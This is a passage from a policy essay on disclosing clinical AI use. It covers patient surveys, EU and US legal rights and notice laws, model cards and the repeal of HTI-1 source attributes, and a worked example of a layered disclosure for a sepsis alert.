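The scheme depends heavily on how well clinicians catch errors, which few hospitals have measured. A hospital that overestimates how well its clinicians do this might class a tool as low-risk and not tell patients about it.

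Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* makes this its main criticism, noting that Mello and her co-authors concede that automation bias and lack of time weaken review. It cites a 2025 survey in which only 8% of healthcare organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks. Hospitals also have a reason to underestimate the risk, because telling patients nothing takes the least work.

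The commentary also objects that if patients are too overwhelmed for more information, they cannot be reliable checkers of AI's work. This objection is less convincing, because the daughter needs no medical training to see that a summary omits her mother's penicillin allergy, and she has one document to check instead of a list of every tool in the hospital. The commentary favors having a competent intermediary assess AI for patients, but acknowledges that no such body exists in healthcare.

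Telling patients about AI may also make them think less of good care. According to Stanford Law School, the *JAMA* article cites evidence that patients found AI-drafted messages more empathetic than doctors' own, but rated the same messages significantly lower once they knew AI was involved. A hospital that wants good ratings therefore has a motive not to tell patients. But these ratings do not measure patients' trust in their doctor or how they would react to discovering the AI later. Mello says disclosure could create distrust or earn trust through candour, and warns that the use of AI will come to light in any lawsuit.

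### What patients say they want

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Of these adults, 72% considered it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about using AI in their care. Only 16% knew that a provider had used it, while 37% said none had and 46% were unsure. Among those who knew, 22% said they understood the use extremely or very well.

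The survey also asked about particular tasks. Pew Research Center (2026), which ran it, put these questions to about half the sample, 1,737 people.

| Task performed with AI | Provider should tell me | No need |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing scans | 81% | 10% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 10% |
| Explaining laboratory results | 80% | 11% |
| Taking notes at an appointment | 72% | 18% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% | 25% |
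| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 33% |

People therefore distinguish between tasks, as Mello and her co-authors do, but a majority wants notice even about scheduling, which the *JAMA* scheme would probably exempt. But it is easy to say yes in a survey, and this one did not test whether respondents would read the notices or choose differently afterwards. White adults were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want notice about the three clinical tasks at the top of the table. This means a hospital guided only by demand could neglect some of the patients most exposed to bias, though it doesn't refute the argument in *Race in the Machine*.

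Among respondents, 63% also wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had. Enthusiasm for the technology may be falling too. A poll for Ohio State University's medical centre found that 42% of Americans were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024, according to HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026).

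*Community perspectives on health AI* (Ryan, Sielaff and colleagues, 2026) reports on five online deliberations held in 2024 with 159 Michigan residents. Surveys mostly collect quick opinions, but these sessions each lasted five and a half hours and included expert talks, so participants had time to learn about the subject. They still wanted to know when and how clinicians use AI, how it affects decisions, its risks and benefits, and who is responsible for it. The group was more diverse than most, with 35% African American and 21% Middle Eastern or North African participants, but 47% worked in healthcare, so they may have known more than other patients.

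Patients may support being told about AI more strongly than being able to opt out of it. For *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 members of patient advisory councils in one US hospital network and interviewed 20 of them. On a scale from 1 to 5, support averaged 4.48 for informing all patients and 3.33 for an opt-out. Giving AI sole responsibility for treatment decisions scored 1.38. All but one of the 21 were white and most had degrees, so these averages are weak evidence about patients in general.

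Stein and colleagues conclude that a doctor need not mention overruling the AI, because patients expect her to make the final decision. A patient harmed by that decision might disagree. The mock jurors in the radiology experiment judged a radiologist more harshly when she had missed something the AI had found.

Some patients do not want to know whether AI is used in their care. "If a plumber comes to my house, I don't ask what tool he uses," one man said in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. Another man wanted to be told if AI had influenced his physician's opinion. A short notice with more detail on request would suit both men better than a long explanation for everyone.

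### Contesting a decision or refusing AI

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have made the fullest case for giving patients more than notice that AI is being used. In a 2020 paper on contestable AI diagnosis, they argued that patients should be able to challenge a system's use of data, its possible biases, its performance, and the division of work between it and the clinicians. A patient could then object that her record contains someone else's blood test, or that nobody has tested the model on people like her. Each kind of objection requires different information, but she could make any of them without examining the algorithm.

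Ploug and Holm later added a right to a second opinion. *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2022) argues that this opinion need not come from a physician. A second AI system could be quick and cheap, but two systems trained on similar data may make the same mistake, and their agreement would then falsely reassure the patient. A physician can also repeat the first system's mistake if she sees its output before examining the case. The right is therefore worth little unless the second opinion is independent of the first.

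A right to contest also helps only those who use it, and most patients whose insurers refused them a nursing-facility stay did not appeal.

Ploug and Holm, in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence*, give three grounds for letting patients withdraw from AI altogether. Physicians help patients form and act on their own values, AI systems can be biased and opaque, and patients may have rational concerns about how AI will affect healthcare and society.

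The last of these has attracted the most criticism. Hatherley objects that patients also have rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers control which services people get, yet nobody thinks patients may refuse it and still receive treatment. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) supports the right but rejects this basis for it, because somebody would have to judge whether each patient's ideology or religion was rational.

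Hatherley distinguishes a right to refuse decisions made entirely by AI from a right to refuse any use of AI. A clinic can honour the narrower right by having a clinician look at the case. The broader right may require two parallel services, one with AI and one without, and it becomes impractical once manufacturers build machine learning into ordinary scanners.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI saved radiologists about 48,000 readings. If one woman in ten had refused AI and had her mammogram read by the usual two radiologists, the programme would have lost about a tenth of that saving, or 4,800 readings. That loss seems manageable. Refusing might have done more harm to the women themselves, since screening with AI found a larger share of cancers.

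In a clinic with no specialist, refusing AI may mean going without the test. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* makes the general point that a right of refusal is of little use when there is no alternative.

In 2025 Ploug, Holm and three co-authors criticised the EU's AI Act for regulating medical AI by its level of risk, in a commentary summarised in the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*. They argue that this approach fails to account for differences in patients' preferences or long-term effects on the health system, and leaves patients powerless in the regulatory process. They want patients to have the right to request an explanation, give or withdraw consent, get a second opinion, and refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data about them without their consent.

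The point about preferences is sound, because a regulator approves a device for everyone, while patients with the same risk can reasonably choose differently. But individual rights are a poor remedy for bias across a population, because a single patient cannot detect it. These rights would have to supplement regulation of the system, not replace it.

### What European law gives the individual

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person can ask an organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about her. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase means in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because her credit was insufficient according to an automated assessment.

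The court held that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

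The court's suggestion is in effect a counterfactual explanation, like the one about lactate for the invented sepsis patient. The words "actually applied" also seem to exclude a plausible account from a language model or explanation method that no one has tested for faithfulness.

Patients have a clear right under Article 15 of the GDPR to learn the software's logic only if the decision was solely automated in the sense of Article 22. Since the SCHUFA ruling, such a decision can include a score that someone else relies on heavily. If a doctor actually examines the patient and reaches her own decision, the patient has no clear right to this information. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* notes that patients also lack a specific right not to be subject to automated medical decisions. According to *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*,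 a proposed EU charter of digital patients' rights would create one.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which a human takes part. It lets a person ask the organisation that made a decision for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system and significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

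The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not cover most diagnostic devices. It applies only to high-risk uses listed in Annex III, whereas diagnostic devices are normally high-risk because they are products under EU safety law. Annex III does include emergency triage, eligibility for public healthcare, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. A woman whom triage software wrongly ranked as low-risk could therefore ask for an explanation, but a woman whose cancer was missed by image-reading software normally could not, although her injury might be worse.

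Critics say the Act does little for patients. *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* says the Act emphasises obligations over new rights, apart from a right to complain, and *From Bench to Bedside* quotes the objection that it establishes no duties to the people affected. Article 86 is an exception to both statements, but it covers only listed uses, so the criticism still holds for most diagnosis.

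Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required that people be told when they interact directly with an AI system such as a chatbot, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 goes further and requires that patients be told whenever clinicians use AI in their care.

### Notice laws in California and Texas

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical matters. The message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are those that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

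The exemption for reviewed messages gives clinics a reason to have someone check what AI writes, which may prevent harm. But the law sets no minimum for the review, so a patient may lose the right to know that AI wrote a message even if the doctor only glanced at the draft. The law also exempts the emails for which Mello and her co-authors recommend a notice. They want patients to look for errors the doctor may have missed, but California drops the notice on the assumption that the doctor's review is enough. The law doesn't cover the sepsis alert either, because the alert goes to a nurse.

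Texas requires disclosure even when a clinician has reviewed the AI's output. Under SB 1188, in force since September 2025, a practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates and tell the patient about its use. Since January 2026, HB 149 has also required providers to disclose AI used in a health service or treatment by the date they first provide that service or treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Neither notice rule entitles the patient to an explanation of the output or to care without AI.

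## What usable disclosure would have to contain

When a doctor in Texas tells a patient that software helped with her diagnosis, the patient still doesn't know how often the software is wrong or what she can do if she doubts it. The doctor may not know either. Disclosure is usable when it gives people the information they need to act, and the people involved with a clinical AI system have different things to do.

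| Reader | Task | What the task requires |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Ask about, contest or refuse the AI's part in her care | That AI took part, how often it is wrong, which facts about her it used, whom to contact, and whether she can have care without it |
| Clinician | Judge whether an output fits this patient | What the score predicts, how many alerts are right on this ward, and what the model cannot take into account |
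| Hospital | Choose a system and monitor it | Test results from similar hospitals and its own, the workload at each threshold, and notice of updates |
| Regulator or researcher | Audit the system | Scores and outcomes for all patients, including those with no alert, and the decisions of reviewers |

A fact that one reader needs may be useless to another. A hospital wants to know where the training data came from so that it can compare those patients with its own, but a nurse on a night shift cannot use that information. Which details are disclosed also matters more than how many. For a patient whom the cost-based algorithm left out of a care programme, the line "this score predicts spending" would have been more useful than fifty pages on statistical methods.

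### Five formats compared

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that developers publish with a trained model to describe its intended use, data and accuracy. Their main concern was that a good average can hide poor results for some people, so the card reports accuracy separately for different groups.

In 2020 Sendak and colleagues adapted the idea for clinicians as the Model Facts label, a single page, with Duke University's sepsis model as the example. The label included a warning to doctors not to use the model in intensive care, or after a patient's first episode of sepsis, without further evaluation. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, later produced a longer card for vendors to complete.

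The US made a similar list a legal requirement through a rule called HTI-1. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the standards for certified health-record software, issued the rule. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools and 13 for tools that apply published evidence. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says users had to be able to reach a plain-language description of these attributes on the screen or through a link. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* explains that a record vendor also had to supply the attributes for another company's model if it offered that model as part of its certified product.

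The EU's equivalent is Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to give instructions for use to the organisations that deploy them. It will apply on the same postponed timetable as the Act's rules on human oversight.

| Information | Model card (2019) | Model Facts (2020) | CHAI card | HTI-1 | Article 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and known limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
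| Who paid for development | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training data | Yes | Place and period | Yes | Yes | Where appropriate |
| Accuracy | Developer chooses the measures | Includes positive predictive value at a set sensitivity | Developer chooses | Developer chooses | Developer chooses |
| Accuracy by patient group | Yes | No separate field | Yes | Yes | Where appropriate |
| Accuracy at the reader's own hospital | No | Yes | No | Yes, if available | No |
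| Studies of patients' outcomes | No | Yes, if available | Partly | Yes, if available | No |
| Reasons for one patient's output | No | No | No | No | Only whether the system can provide them |
| How often reviewers overrule it | No | No | No | No | No |

All five formats describe a model in general, so a doctor could not use them to find out why a particular patient scored 0.37. None requires the override rate, so a hospital could complete any of them without learning whether its reviewers ever disagree with the software. Article 13 does require a description of the human oversight measures and of how the system keeps logs.

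HTI-1 required information on external validation only "if available", so a developer that had none could comply by stating that it was not available. That statement was still useful, because buyers could learn from it that nobody had supplied evidence from other hospitals, which a marketing brochure would have left out. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* describes the purpose of disclosure as helping organisations judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

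### The end of the US requirement

Vendors had to provide the attributes from January 2025. In December 2025, ONC proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, and said in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* that it would "fully remove" the model-card requirements. It published the final rule on 28 October 2026, and the removal takes effect on 28 December.

According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), the rule ends vendors' duties to support the attributes, to let users see and modify them, and to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC scaled back its other proposed cuts, deleting 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed. Certification is officially voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, so a requirement on vendors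 reaches most of the market.

ONC's main reason was that, according to developers, most clinical users did not engage with the cards. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post critical of the change, gives two further reasons from the rule, that compliance costs discouraged investment and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI when it proposed the change. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that developers will have more time for what healthcare providers need. The government expects the whole rule to save about $1.55 billion, but most of the deleted criteria have nothing to do with AI.

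Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments on the label opposed removing it. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would have to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-software vendors, welcomed the rule in general terms without mentioning model cards.

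Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports ONC's response to the wider complaint about shifting costs. ONC expects that customers already pay for the removed functions and may be able to see the price of each if vendors keep charging for them. It also assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology instead of cutting prices. A hospital that wants the attributes could therefore face a separate charge for them while its existing bill stays the same.

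The evidence of non-use is easy to believe, even though it came from the companies that bore the cost, which had less than a year of experience when ONC made its proposal. A doctor with 40 seconds per alert won't follow a link to 31 fields. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to ask hospital leaders and developers to "show me the source attributes!", which suggests the agency didn't expect clinicians to come across the information in ordinary work.

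But the complaint that the cards go unused only counts against them as something to read at the bedside. Some commenters pointed out that the real readers are a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, who need the cards when they choose a system and again when they compare its performance with what the vendor promised. ONC could have answered the complaint by putting one or two figures on the alert and keeping the rest on file.

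Vendors can continue to supply the cards, and hospitals can require them by contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody to draft the clause or read the cards. Nonalgorithmic also notes that many tools inside record software fall outside FDA review. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but has not committed to new transparency requirements.

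### How much companies publish

Developers disclose little when disclosure is voluntary. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr and colleagues scored the public documentation of 14 radiology products with a CE mark, which permits sale in the EU. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. The documentation often omitted information about training data, ethical considerations and limits on use.

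American devices did no better. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) gave the public summaries of 1,012 devices an average transparency score of 3.3 out of 17. More than half of the summaries gave no measure of performance, and nearly half reported no clinical study. The average rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and the UK published guiding principles in 2021.

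Hospitals may receive more information than the public does, but the documents they receive have had gaps too. Lu and colleagues (2022) compared Epic's documentation for 12 of its models with 15 sets of reporting guidelines and found that it typically covered about 39% of the relevant items.

Antonissen and colleagues (2025) found peer-reviewed evidence for 66% of 173 AI radiology products sold in Europe, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. A hospital would still have to find the papers and work out whether they tested the version it is buying.

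Scores of this kind weight every item equally, so a developer can earn as many points for describing its model's architecture as for reporting how many cancers the model misses. They also don't show whether a company never tested its system on older patients or tested it and kept the results private. An auditor can tell only if the company has to write "not tested", which is why HTI-1's field for missing information was useful.

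### What readers understand

Doctors often misjudge what a positive test result means when they see the disease's prevalence and the test's accuracy as percentages. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 physicians diagnostic problems, some using percentages and others using natural frequencies, which are counts of people from one group. The physicians found the right answer in 10% of cases with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies.

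In percentages, 5% of patients have sepsis, and the sepsis alert fires for 90% of them and for 10% of the others. In natural frequencies, of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis and 45 of those trigger an alert, as do 95 of the 950 without sepsis. A reader of the second version only has to compare 45 with 95.

Many readers get the answer wrong even when the figures are given as natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled results from 35 articles and found that about 24% of answers were correct with natural frequencies and 4% with percentages. A label should therefore give the final answer, "45 of 140", so that a busy reader doesn't have to work it out.

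Percentages can be easier to understand than counts. In a randomised trial with 2,944 US adults, Woloshin and Schwartz (2011) tested ways of presenting the benefits and harms of drugs, and people understood simple percentages slightly better than counts. Participants compared two risks and did not have to reason backwards from a test result. They did worst with a format whose denominator varied between 100, 1,000 and 10,000, which could mean comparing 3 in 100 with 5 in 1,000.

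Hospitals also tend to write above their patients' reading level. Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2003) found that the sample consent text of US medical schools had an average reading level of grade 10.6, about that of a 16-year-old pupil. Only 8% of the schools that had set a reading standard met it in their own text.

Where the information appears probably matters as much as how it is worded. The physicians who did better when shown ChatGPT-5.1's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case did not have to open anything to see them. Their trial tested the two together, so it can't show whether the accuracy figure alone would have helped.

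### A layered disclosure for the sepsis alert

The invented hospital could divide its disclosure into a patient's notice, a clinician's label and a set of records for auditors. The notice might read:

> Our computers check your records each hour for signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. About 45 of every 140 alerts are right. The computers miss about 5 of every 50 people with sepsis. A doctor checks you before treating you. Always tell us if you feel worse. You can ask about an alert or ask for a second doctor.

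A standard formula, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, estimates how hard this is to read:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The notice has 60 words in six sentences and 86 syllables, if each numeral counts as one. That gives 3.9 + 16.9 − 15.6, or about grade 5. Counting the syllables in each numeral as spoken raises the grade to between 6 and 7. The formula only measures the length of words and sentences, so the hospital should also ask some patients what they think "45 of 140" means. It could test a version that gives the rates out of 100, saying that 32 of every 100 alerts are right and that the software misses 10 of every 100 people with sepsis.

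The notice tells the patient that the absence of an alert doesn't prove she is well, which gives her a reason to speak up. It leaves out her own score, the reasons for it, the name of the vendor and the system's accuracy for people like her. It also offers no way to refuse the software, because this hospital runs it on every record and implying a choice would be false. The sentence about the doctor must also be true, so if the hospital later lets an alert trigger the first dose of antibiotics automatically, it must rewrite the notice first.

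The clinician's label should appear with the alert itself. Some of the entries here are invented for the example.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Predicts | Sepsis by clinical criteria, not billing codes |
| Tested on | 1,000 adults on this hospital's general wards; not children or intensive care patients |
| When it fires | 45 of 140 patients had sepsis (plausible range 25% to 40%) |
| When it is silent | 5 of 860 patients had sepsis |
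| This patient | Score 0.37, threshold 0.30; heart rate from 14:05, white-cell count from 06:30 |
| Has no information on | Confusion, or anything relatives report |
| Last checked | Date and software version |
| To report a fault | Number of the safety officer, who can pause the alert |

The line about this patient shows which measurements the software used and when staff took them, so a doctor can notice that the white-cell count predates the operation. It doesn't explain why those measurements produced a score of 0.37. The hospital could add reasons if it had tested the explanation method on this model and found it faithful, but until then a list of plausible factors might mislead doctors more than giving no reasons. The label also omits the training data and the formula because a doctor can't use them at the bedside.

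Auditors need records more than prose. For this alert, the hospital would keep:

- every score, including those below the threshold, with the time, the input values and the software version;
- the threshold, who set it, and the reasons for each change;
- for each alert, who reviewed it, how long they took and what they decided;
- which patients developed sepsis, whether or not an alert fired, and the definition used;
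- each patient's ward, age, sex and ethnicity;
- test results from before and after each update;
- complaints, injuries and any periods when staff switched the alert off.

An auditor could use these records to find missed cases, drift and rubber-stamping, but might not be able to explain them, because the records leave out the formula and the code. Researchers found the cause of the bias in the cost-based algorithm because they also had its prediction target. An auditor should therefore get the prediction target too, and a way to rerun the model on altered records. Even then, the auditor would need a comparison group to tell whether earlier alerts saved lives.

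One hospital may also have too few records to assess fairness. If 10 of the 50 patients with sepsis belong to a minority group and the alert catches 9 of them, its sensitivity for that group is 90%. But the plausible range runs from about 60% to 98%, so the alert could be missing very few cases in that group or as many as two in five. To narrow that range, hospitals would have to pool their results, which requires them to record the same things in the same way.

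Medicare's WISeR pilot shows how useful data on reviewers' decisions can be. The Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained records of the pilot through its lawsuit and released a second set in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, the software in Texas approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not approved. This is strong evidence that the review changed decisions, which a statement that "appropriately licensed clinicians" take part could not provide. It doesn't prove that the software was wrong in those 22 cases, because it may only have been passing on doubtful ones. The records also show that CMS sent compliance demands to four of its six vendors in the first three months without announcing it.

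### Secrecy, gaming, overload and blame

Almost nothing in the notice or the label would give away trade secrets, though companies object that disclosure would. Knowing that 45 of 140 alerts are right does not allow a competitor to rebuild the model. The magistrate judge in the UnitedHealth case made a similar distinction when she ordered the company to produce documents on nH Predict's purpose but let it withhold the source code. Companies have a stronger objection to letting outsiders rerun a model, because someone who submits enough records can train a copy on the answers. A company can reduce this risk by limiting the number of queries and requiring auditors to sign a confidentiality agreement. Keeping accuracy figures secret is harder to justify, since it benefits a company mainly by keeping customers uninformed.

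Disclosure can also make a system easier to game. A patient has nothing to gain by faking a high heart rate, but if an insurer published every pair of codes its software accepts, dishonest clinics would learn how to get false claims paid. The insurer could instead give the full list to auditors and tell each patient which rule her claim failed.

Developers may also game disclosure by choosing the most flattering measure. In the preprint on Epic's second sepsis model, two correct methods gave very different numbers of false alerts for the same patients. If a disclosure rule lets vendors choose the method, as HTI-1 did, they will tend to report the lower number. A better rule would specify the calculation, including whether it counts patients or alerts and how long before sepsis begins an alert has to fire.

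The objection about overload holds for long documents. A doctor who spent three minutes on a full card for each of 140 alerts would need seven hours. The objection is much weaker for eight lines that appear with the alert, most of which she needs to learn only once. For patients, a hospital with dozens of tools could keep the full list on a web page and give separate notices only for the few that patients can do something about. But whoever writes a short version decides what most people will never see, so the hospital should fix some of that version's contents in advance, such as the share of alerts that are wrong and the share of cases the tool misses. Then nobody can move an embarrassing figure to the full version.

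A hospital may also use disclosure to shift blame to doctors and patients. If it has told a doctor that most alerts are false, it can say she should have known better, and it can say the same to a patient who signed a form. But disclosure can also help the doctor. Mock jurors in the brain-bleed case were more lenient towards a radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. The hospitals that opposed HTI-5 feared that without disclosure they would be held responsible for systems they could not assess.

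A disclosure's usefulness depends on whether the reader has the power to act on it. A warning that two alerts in three are false is fair to a doctor who is allowed to dismiss alerts and has time to examine the patient. If the hospital gives her 40 seconds per alert and penalises her for overrides, the same warning mainly protects the hospital. The hospital should then also disclose how much time it allows, who chose the threshold and who can switch the system off, because it is responsible for these.
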